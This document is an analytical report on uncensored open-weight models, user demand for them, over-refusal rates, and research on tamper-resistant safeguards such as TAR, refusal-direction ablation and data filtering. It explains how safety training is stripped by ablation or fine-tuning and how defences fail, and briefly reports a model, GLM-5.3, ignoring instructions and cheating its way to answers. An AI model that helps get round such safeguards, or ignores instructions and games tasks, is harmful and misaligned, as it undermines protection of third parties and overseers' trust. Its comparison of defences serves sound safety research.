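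*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same evaluation.

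No customer wants a model that ignores instructions, so this failure can't be a commercial choice, as weak refusals could be. Z.ai had tried to prevent some of it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the company's efforts to stop the model from exploiting loopholes that earn a reward without solving the task. A company that follows the leading developers may very much want the parts of alignment other than refusals and still not know how to produce them. Copying the leaders' practices then helps only if the leaders have solved the problem themselves.

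### Governments

Like companies, governments sometimes want fewer refusals because part of their lawful work looks like misconduct to a model trained for the general public. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's experiment, described earlier, is a well-documented case. Telling the model that it was working for the court also reduced refusals, so a court willing to tolerate an occasional refusal might leave the weights unchanged. Soldiers and intelligence analysts presumably have this problem more often, since their work can include planning an attack.

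A government with enough influence doesn't need to remove safeguards itself, because developers will do it on request. To measure what the strongest models can do, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters around them switched off, though the refusals trained into the models remained. The American developers gave a government body access that they deny the public, without having to publish a version that anyone else could copy. Vonk remarks that comparisons between American and Chinese models mostly show who gets the version without safeguards.

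This arrangement depends on a working relationship between the government and the developer. A government that builds on a foreign open-weight model may have no such relationship, and the behaviour it wants to change may be political. Taiwan, for example, has reason to change Chinese models that refuse to discuss subjects on which Beijing enforces an official line. Refusal ablation would solve only part of its problem, because the ablated Qwen model tested by Ko, the Taiwanese legislator, still gave Beijing's answer on the status of Taiwan. Changing that answer would take further training about Taiwan, which is more work than removing refusals.

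## Does this demand show that followers do not want inherited alignment?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Applied to uncensored models, it gives an argument with three premises:

1. People who choose an uncensored model prefer it to the original.
2. What they reject in the original is its alignment.
3. They are typical of followers.

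The evidence suggests that a minority of followers want a model that obeys them without applying someone else's limits, and that most seem to run whatever they are given. It does not support the broader conclusion that would follow if all three claims are true, which is that the people who build on open-weight models would rather developers did not align them.

### Choosing a model and preferring it

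Downloading an uncensored model takes only disk space and a little time, so it is weaker evidence of a preference than a choice that requires some sacrifice. Many downloads may reflect only curiosity. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members said that once they had paid for the hardware, they could experiment freely. The study also cites earlier research that describes users of open models as nomads, who move on whenever a newer model outperforms the one they have.

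Researchers such as Young and Sokhansanj also download uncensored models, but to test them and not to use them as assistants.

Choosing an uncensored model also doesn't mean giving up the original. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan for computers running Ollama that their owners had left open to the internet. The average number of models on each machine rose from three to four during the year. Someone with several models might use an ordinary one for work and an uncensored one for horror stories, which shows what they prefer for horror stories but little about what they prefer for other uses.

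Paying customers provide better evidence, because people who keep paying for a model presumably want it. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for role-play.

The makers' behaviour is harder to interpret. Among people who used the automated removal tool, 48.7% published only one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning. Some of the people who published only one were probably just trying it out, but others may have stopped because they had the model they wanted.

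So some people do prefer uncensored models, at least for certain tasks, though download counts can't show how many.

### What users are rejecting

Alignment includes following the user's intent, being honest and having no unintended goals, as well as refusing harmful requests. Someone who wanted none of this could download a base model, but it would be a poor assistant because nobody has trained it to follow instructions.

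Makers of uncensored models take care to keep that training. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford explains that he made some of the early ones by removing refusals and answers he considered biased from a set of training conversations, then training the model on the rest exactly as its original developers had. Weidmann, who wrote the automated removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that ablation "turns a model into an answering machine". A model that ignored questions or gave deceptive answers would be no use to his users.

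These users therefore want more of one part of alignment, a model that does what its user intends, since refusals often prevent this. The tests described earlier suggest that they may lose some truthfulness in the process. Few of them are likely to know this, so their choice doesn't show that they reject truthfulness.

### Hartford's case

Hartford wrote his essay in 2023, when developers trained many open chat models on answers generated by ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so models that OpenAI had no part in making inherited its judgement about what to refuse. Hartford thought these models generally reflected American popular culture and law, with a progressive bias. He argued that no single alignment is correct, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve models of their own.

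This is an objection to OpenAI's values, not to alignment. A Muslim who wants a model that respects Islamic teaching wants an aligned model, and an uncensored model is at best a starting point for building one.

Safety training may also make a model less useful for some users than for others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares safety-trained models with versions whose safety training the researchers had reversed, and finds that the loss of usefulness differs between languages. The paper acknowledges that reversing the training may have slightly changed other abilities as well. Still, a developer who tests a model only in English could miss a loss of usefulness for speakers of other languages.

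Hartford next argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A novel may need a character who commits murder, and being curious about how a bomb works is very different from building one. He also appeals to ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster and his car don't refuse to do what he wants, and he sees no reason why a model on his own machine should.

Hartford's last argument is that users need a model without limits as the base for "composable alignment", his term for alignment they put together themselves. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) offers some support, since its researchers added refusals to his own Dolphin models. The paper reports that these models had almost no refusal signal to strengthen, so the researchers first created one with safety instructions in the system prompt and then amplified it in the weights. The version based on Llama 3.1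 8B reached a safety score of 100%, and the models continued to answer harmless requests.

Users can therefore add limits to an uncensored model, but the selective edit of Kimi K2 described earlier shows that they don't always have to start with an uncensored model. Nobody seems to have counted how many people who download one then add their own limits. If hardly anyone does, composable alignment is a good reason for such models to exist but doesn't explain why people download them.

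Even Hartford, a leading maker of uncensored models, expects some followers to want safety training. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist giving dangerous answers, and notes that alignment protects the companies behind them legally and politically.

The forum members Lee and colleagues studied gave reasons much like Hartford's. They called the safety filters of closed models "paternalistic" and compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to set their own safety standards and used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things.

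The word "paternalistic" suggests that some users may resent being lectured as much as being restricted. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds that most models give mainly ethical reasons when they refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of cases. But two Llama 3.1 models usually refused without giving any reason, and the Llama family is the source of 52% of the uncensored models that 10a Labs could trace to a Western model family. Llama models have been popular for years, which must account for much of that share. Still, people clearly want to remove refusals even when the model gives no reason for them.

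### Refusals of harmless requests

Hartford's complaint about legitimate uses depends on how often models refuse harmless requests, known as over-refusal. Over-refusal is rare in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, compares open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots. Most of the models refused between 2% and 4% of the prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 1.7%, Reflection's own model, Beam, refused 2.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rate of over-refusal was probably lower.

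Compliance is much lower for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Reflection AI also tested Beam on human-written conversations about subjects such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Beam complied with 87.7% of the clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of those in a grey area that its developer still considered permissible. Beam is unusually cautious and declined harmful requests more often than any other model in the comparison, so many other open models probably comply with more of the harmless ones.

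Refusals cluster around certain subjects. If they were spread evenly, anyone who sent Beam 30 everyday prompts would have about an even chance of getting at least one. Instead, an accountant might go for months without seeing a refusal and have almost no motive to look for an uncensored model, while a toxicologist might see several in a day and have a strong motive to.

Over-refusal figures also depend on what the developer considers harmful. Reflection AI thinks graphic sexual descriptions are inappropriate for a general-purpose assistant, and puts them in the same category as sexual content about real people who haven't consented. Beam declined 96.0% of the harmful requests in that category, compared with 50.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Beam's developer therefore counts it as correct when the model refuses to write an erotic scene between two fictional adults, which the writer who asked for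 the scene would call over-refusal.

Users who meet too many refusals can often switch to another unmodified model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 research prompts about designing proteins. A third of the prompts concerned harmless human proteins, and the rest concerned toxins or proteins from dangerous organisms. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 was at the top of the range, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused less than 1% of the prompts. A biologist whose prompts Kimi refuses can use DeepSeek without modifying either model.

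However, switching can also mean giving up useful refusals. The researchers wrote another 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and gave each one to every model five times. Kimi refused all 75 times and DeepSeek refused once. xAI's Grok 4.20, which best separated harmless requests from risky ones, also refused all 75 times. Developers can evidently reduce over-refusal without making a model answer everything.

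Some over-refusal comes from filters that aren't included with open-weight models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on OR-Bench-Hard, a test made up of harmless prompts that look harmful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of them and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%, so the classifier caused nearly three quarters of the failures. Frustration with a hosted chatbot may lead someone to download an open-weight model, but an ordinary one would be enough to avoid that kind of filter.

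### The people who didn't choose the model

Weidmann told NPR, in the report on WYSU, that AI is much like a search engine and its use by criminals is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". Hartford likewise holds users responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they would be with a knife or a lighter.

A model that serves only its user works well for an erotic story that nobody but its author will read. It works less well for a scam, where a refusal would protect a victim who never chose the model and whose preference doesn't appear in any download count. Even if every follower preferred an uncensored model, this would show only that users dislike the limits, not that the limits do no good.

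The comparison with a knife is also incomplete because a capable model can supply skills that the user lacks. And punishing the user works only if someone can find him, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer and leaves no records that others can see.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA answered that there will always be bad actors, whichever models are available. That is true, but the models could still affect how many of them succeed. Who is right depends largely on how much a model adds to what a criminal could already find or do. Weidmann's comparison with a search engine seems fair for a small model that repeats what is on the web, but much less fair for a model that can write a working exploit.

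Experts are also divided. In a Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann says most of the demand for ablated models comes from legitimate research, while Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Weidmann offers no figures in the report, and the uses makers advertise suggest more role-play than research.

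Andrew Arditi, whose work led to ablation, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He reportedly wants people to be able to customise a model while keeping some safeguards, as a middle way between complete developer control and the removal of nearly every limit. This would fit Hartford's wish for many different alignments better than a model with no limits does, but it would conflict with his claim that a computer should simply do what its owner wants.

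### Choices that leave no trace

Someone who downloads an uncensored model usually leaves a record of that choice, because the model's name or tags identify it as uncensored. A download of the original doesn't show whether the user valued the refusals, never noticed them, or planned to remove them.

Suppose 1,000 people download a model. Nine hundred never get a refusal that bothers them, 60 get one and reword the request, and 40 switch to an uncensored version. Only those 40 made a visible choice about safety training, and all of them rejected it. Anyone who studied only visible choices would conclude that followers unanimously reject safety training, even though 96% of them kept it.

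Forums similarly overrepresent strong opinions, since people satisfied with a model's refusals have little reason to start a thread about them. Lee and colleagues sampled the most discussed threads on their chosen topics, from a forum whose members already cared enough to run models at home. The comments are good evidence of why people want uncensored models, but they can't show how common that wish is.

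Defaults also matter. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 499 (30%) use models from the Dolphin family. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the models' place in Ollama's library, which lets a developer add one with a single command. Even people who have decided to use an uncensored model often seem to choose the one easiest to install. Convenience probably matters even more to people who have no opinion about refusals.

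SentinelLABS's scan gives some evidence of what people run. It found 175,108 machines, of which at least 201, or about 0.1%, had standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safety guidelines. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families under every weighting the researchers used. The true share of uncensored use must be higher than 0.1%, because the scan captured only some of the instructions and a machine listed under Llama might be running an ablated version. The sample is also unusual, because Ollama can't be reached from the internet unless the machine's owner changes a setting.

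Running an ordinary model also doesn't show that someone wants the safety training, because people tend to use the default. Many would probably have run an uncensored version just as readily if it had been listed first.

### Four followers

A novelist writing about a serial killer might download an uncensored model because her current one helps with the plot but refuses to write two of the murders. She would still want the new model to follow her outline and tell her honestly when a chapter drags. If the original had written the two scenes, she would have had no reason to replace it and might never have found out that it also refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. Her download is evidence only that she did not want one limit on fiction.

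A security tester has a similar complaint, with more at stake. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) finds that when people defending computer systems asked for help, models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They also refused more often when told that the work was authorised, possibly because they treated the explanation as a trick. In the Swiss court's experiment, by contrast, naming the court halved the refusal rate.

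The tester therefore can't always solve the problem by explaining herself. But she wants fewer refusals on only one subject, and she has good reason to want the model to keep resisting instructions hidden in the malware she is studying. An ordinary model with looser limits may be enough, as it was for Hugging Face's security team during the July break-in.

A fraudster wants a model that follows his intent and is honest with him while writing convincing lies to other people. If it reported that a broken phishing page worked, he would lose money. He therefore wants most of the alignment that the novelist wants, but rejects the part that protects his victims. He may not need an uncensored model for every step, though, because a polite email asking a customer to confirm a payment looks harmless by itself.

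The last follower is a company that uses an open-weight model to summarise invoices. An engineer installed the standard version two years ago, and nobody has thought about its refusals since because it doesn't refuse to summarise invoices. If the developer had released the same model without safety training, the company would be using that instead. Its managers would probably say in a survey that they want a safe model, but they have never chosen a version because of its safety training or lack of it.

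The novelist, the tester and the fraudster each add one to the download count for uncensored models, and the company adds at least one to the count for the original. These counts don't distinguish the fraudster from the novelist or show that the company never made a choice.

### Three hypotheses

Followers might want no alignment at all, want a model aligned only to themselves, or keep whatever alignment their model comes with. Each hypothesis predicts something different.

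| Situation | They want no alignment | They want alignment to themselves alone | They keep whatever is supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can choose any type of model | Base models are as popular as assistants | Obedient assistants without refusals are most popular | The easiest model to install is most popular |
| The original is the default, with an uncensored version one click away | Most switch | Most switch | Most stay |
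| Developers reduce over-refusal | Demand for uncensored models stays the same | Demand falls only a little, because some refusals remain | Little changes |
| An uncensored version turns out to lie to its users | They don't mind | They leave it | Few notice |

The idea that followers want no alignment fits poorly even for people who choose uncensored models, because the makers of those models keep the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Many of these people seem to want a model aligned to themselves. For followers in general, the third hypothesis fits best, because uncensored models make up only a small share of downloads, and even the developers who build on them seem to care more about easy installation than about a wide choice.

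Each hypothesis can be true of different people, so it is more useful to ask how many followers each one describes. The novelist fits none of them exactly, because she needs only a model with slightly different limits, not one that obeys her in everything. Hartford's Muslims and Republicans are in the same position.

An experiment with defaults would help to sort these groups. A program such as Ollama could randomly give new users either the ordinary version of a model or one that refuses fewer harmless requests, and let them switch with one click. This wouldn't require giving anyone an uncensored model. With users' permission, the program could record which version they were running a month later. If nearly everyone kept the version they started with, the default would explain most of what followers run. If people ended up on the milder version whichever one they started with, over-refusal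 would be a real motive. Those who still looked for a fully uncensored model would be the ones who want more than milder limits.

An easier test could use public data. If over-refusal drives demand, model families that refuse more harmless requests should have more downloads of uncensored versions per download of the original. The comparison would need models of similar size and age, because few people can run a model as large as Beam at home, whatever its refusal rate. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. A survey would also help if it sampled from everyone who downloads ordinary models, including people who have never posted on a forum.

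### When a small minority matters

Suppose a million people use a model, 50,000 of them use an uncensored version, and 100 of those are serious criminals. The uncensored users are only 5% of the total, so they poorly represent what followers in general run. But each criminal needs only one working copy, and the refusals in the other 950,000 copies don't protect the victims.

It doesn't take many people to supply uncensored models. 10a Labs found that other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of one account's 192 uncensored models, and that three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies. Harm isn't proportional to the number of users either. A fraudster who automates his messages can reach thousands of people, and one successful attack with a biological weapon could outweigh everything else that people do with these models.

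Other risks depend on which version most people use. If a model gives its user false figures, or follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email, the damage grows with the number of companies that rely on it. The default version's honesty and resistance to hijacking matter a great deal for those risks, even though hardly anyone chose the model for those qualities.

Developers could probably win back novelists and security testers by reducing over-refusal. Downloads of uncensored models would then fall, perhaps by a lot, but fraudsters would still want these models and be able to find them.

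## How well do tamper-resistant safeguards hold?

Reducing over-refusal would not stop fraudsters, so a developer who wants to deny them dangerous help has to make the safeguards in the weights hard to remove. Researchers have tried three main approaches: training a model against simulated attacks, spreading refusal so widely through the model that no single edit removes it, and leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

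Outside testers have broken most of the defences that rely on simulated attacks. Spreading refusal works well against ablation, but there is little evidence that it survives fine-tuning. Leaving knowledge out of the training data has produced the strongest results, although it can't protect safeguards that depend on how a model behaves.

### What counts as success

Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence succeeds if removing it takes a lot of work. In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights slightly, so the number of steps is a rough measure of the attacker's effort.

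A claim that a model resists 500 steps also depends on which attacks the testers tried. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare such claims to household safe ratings. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. Developers of tamper-resistant models should likewise state which attacks they tested and for how long.

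Success also depends on how much of the model's ordinary ability the defence preserves. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting the weights with random noise would make a model very hard to misuse, but also useless.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine safety and ability in a single measure. At regular points during an attack, they calculate a tamper resistance score:

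TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Here t is the number of fine-tuning steps so far. Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Adding up the score over an attack of T steps gives the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

In practice they test the model every 100 steps, and they report the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

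A model that gets 60% of the hazardous questions wrong (its safety) and 60% of the general ones right (its capability) scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If an attack teaches it enough biology to cut its safety to 0.4, the score falls to 0.24. A defence that raised safety to 0.9 but cut capability to 0.2 would score 0.18. Because the integral covers the whole attack, it also distinguishes a model that resists for 400 steps from one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally unsafe.

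Neither the number of steps nor the integral measures how much an attack costs. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than paying for computing, but Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much of an obstacle it is.

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is the most closely studied defence of this type. During training, the developer attacks a copy of the model, measures what the attack recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.

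Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they first added an ordinary safeguard, which trained the model to turn texts on the subject into random internal states. They then trained the model to make the following quantity as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps. E is the average over attacks that use different data. L_TR is a penalty for what the attacked model can still do with D_TR, a collection of texts on the dangerous subject.

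L_retain is a penalty for losing ordinary ability, which the researchers measured on a collection of harmless texts, D_retain:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the model's error in predicting a harmless text x. The rest of the formula penalizes the squared distance between the model's internal states for that text now, h_θ(x), and those from before the tamper-resistance training began, h_θ₀(x). This discourages changes to how the model processes harmless text. The two λs set the balance between resistance and ability. For biology, the researchers gave resistance four times the weight of ability.

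How well the safeguard holds depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. Tamirisa and colleagues tried rewarding the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, but the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, which barely slowed the attacker. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for uncertainty, meaning that it spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all the candidates for each next token in a dangerous text. By the end of training with this version, the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

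Improving the original weights requires calculating how changes to them would affect the attacked copy, and tracing that effect back through 64 steps may not be feasible. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so the training program applies to the original whatever change would improve the attacked copy. This approximation let the researchers run 750 rounds of training on a model with 8 billion parameters.

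They tested the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons. The questions aren't hazardous themselves. Random guessing would score 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, and most of the attacks were 500 steps long.

| Subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, with TAR |
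|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

None of the earlier defences in the comparison held up nearly as well as TAR. With the best of them, biosecurity accuracy rose back to 61.3% after the same attacks. But TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a lot for a developer whose customers compare models by such scores.

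The safeguards also had some failures that the averages don't show. Four of the 26 biosecurity attacks brought accuracy back to 60% or more, and two others brought it above 50%. These failures matter because an attacker needs only one method that works and can share it with others.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded on average 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 63.9% against the TAR version. The TAR version was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1 for the original.

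The claims for TAR have shrunk. In a 2024 preprint, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues said it withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, with attacks of up to 5,000. The version published under the same title the following year claims hundreds.

### When outsiders repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google re-tested the biology version of TAR and a second defence called RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

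Qi and colleagues used the original teams' models and code to run three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with random variation between runs. The published figures fell within the range of their results, so nothing suggests that the original team misreported them. But the most successful run of each attack raised biosecurity accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. RepNoise also failed in some repeated runs. Small changes to the attacks made them succeed more reliably against both defences.

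The re-tests also showed that the defences hadn't removed what they were meant to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text that contained none of the restricted material, and the model recovered much of its accuracy on the restricted questions. The new text couldn't have taught it those facts, so they must still have been in the weights. A model protected with RepNoise recovered much of its ability to answer harmful questions after training on just 100 harmless examples.

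A multiple-choice test can miss knowledge that a model still has. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing on questions in the standard format, but above 45% on the same questions in a different format. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it refused too many harmless biology questions.

These problems are common. Casper and colleagues report that developers often say their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have found that even the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues still think defences like TAR may be useful because they could make attacks harder in some cases. A weaker defence could also help a company avoid accidentally losing its model's refusals.

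### Spreading refusal through the model

Ablation is easy because a single direction controls much of refusal, so another approach is to make refusal depend on more of the model. One way is to train the model on longer refusals, after which ablation removes few of them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, a 2025 paper, also measures the drawbacks of this training.

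Training on longer refusals lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.5% and 1.3% before any attack, far less than TAR did. Ablation also damaged these models more than ordinary ones, and none remained fully coherent. An attacker would therefore get a model that mostly refused and sometimes wrote nonsense. The paper suggests that the training had tied refusal more closely to the model's general functioning.

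Developers may be able to get some of this benefit by varying the wording of the refusals in their training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same few words, each example pushes the model in much the same direction, and the refusal signal becomes concentrated in a few dimensions. More varied openings spread the signal out and made it harder to remove. This defence would take very little effort, but a case study of one small model can't show whether it works on large ones.

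Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, give models several separate ways to refuse, so that they still refuse when some of these fail. They compare ordinary models to a safety system that stops protecting people when one part breaks. In their method, they find a direction that controls refusal, block it, and train the model until it refuses with that direction blocked. Then they find the direction the model now relies on, block both, and train again, for up to ten rounds.

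In Llama 3 8B, blocking all ten directions at once raised harmful compliance only from 0% to 1%. A second version was trained with only the latest direction blocked in each round, so it could keep using the earlier ones. It complied with 97% of harmful requests once all ten were blocked. Blocking every earlier direction during training evidently made the model develop real backups.

The 1% figure should be treated with some caution, because the final round of training covered exactly this situation. An attacker would look for the directions the finished model uses, which might be different. Coalson and Hong also found that the last five directions were barely active when the model received harmful requests. They think the model may have begun to encode refusal in ways their method of finding directions doesn't capture.

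Most of the tests involved jailbreaks, which don't change the weights. Six types of jailbreak succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models. The models also complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 70.5–77.8% for models with other defences. These results make the method attractive for a company running its own chatbot, whether or not it stops people who can edit the weights.

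Other defences against ablation do similarly well against the attack they were built for. Young cites one that cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%, and another that cut it by about 95%. A third, which plants a false signal so that the attacker removes the wrong direction, lowered one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%.

Defences built for one kind of attack can fail badly against another. Young also cites tests in which ablation succeeded 79–98% of the time on models built to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99% on an undefended model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) proposes adding simulated ablation to the training of defended models. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), variants of ablation still got past that defence 49–68% of the time when its developers tested it.

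*Fool's Gold* therefore assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals. Young describes a defence that, once refusals are removed, turns most answers to hazardous requests into convincing falsehoods. A would-be poisoner might waste weeks on a recipe that doesn't work, but a toxicologist who removed the refusals for her work would also get false answers, and she might trust them. The developer would be deliberately giving up one part of the model's alignment, its honesty, to protect another, its refusal to help with harm.

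### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering dangerous information out of training data protects an open-weight model, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data, and for the others they removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

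Their filter searches each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". If a document contains at least two, a small classifier checks whether it is actually about the dangerous subject. Most documents never reach the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which was 8.42% of those in the main stage of training. This certainly removed a lot of harmless biology.

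Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biosecurity questions, so a model could do fairly well without knowing any biology. To measure real knowledge, the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

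The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the best defences added after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either. This result is expected if the knowledge really is missing, and it is the opposite of what Qi and colleagues found with TAR.

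The attack cost only about $70, though, at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 GPU-hours. Anthropic's team spent more than 60 times as much removing refusals from GLM-5.3, although that model is far larger. O'Brien and colleagues showed that $70 of training was not enough to restore the knowledge, but a state or a well-funded group could spend a thousand times that.

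An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because he can put the missing facts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The filtered models had never learned the dangerous facts, but they answered well when the researchers supplied the relevant abstract with each question.

A defence called circuit breaking helped with this weakness. It is a form of post-training that scrambles the internal states that dangerous text produces, and models trained with it often failed to answer even when given the abstract. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

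O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows the field might likewise find and combine papers better than one that doesn't. They know of no direct tests of this in large models.

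The team also tried teaching the models false biology, because false knowledge might be even harder to correct than missing knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

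Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the best-known models with filtered training data. They think the outcome may depend on filtering details that developers rarely publish. It's also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, would need much stricter filters.

### Comparing the defences

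Most developers choose which attacks to test their defences against, so their results are hard to compare. TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, puts every model through the same nine attacks, two of which imitate harmless fine-tuning. It tries 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, then keeps the most harmful result within the 10% limit on lost knowledge, measured with MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic test. A grader scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

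All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. Of these defences, only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case score, by 0.12. However, the TAR model answered about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

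Another of the five, ReFAT, trained the model to keep refusing under simulated ablation. It gave no clear protection against the attacks in TamperBench, most of which use fine-tuning. There is little outside evidence on whether defences against ablation also stop fine-tuning, but this result suggests they may not.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about the same as guessing, and the attacked models still gave harmful answers. Four others made almost no difference to the two assistant models. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

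Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, Booster lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. Few determined attackers would limit themselves this way, but an insurer might do something similar by accident if it fine-tuned a model on claims letters that included a few harmful examples. Booster could be useful to that insurer.

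These findings may not be final. In their first abstract, from February 2026, Hossain and colleagues named a method called Triplet as a leading defence. They did not repeat this in the version published in August, where they concluded that current defences mostly fail. Nearly all the models they tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in a smaller set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to attack.

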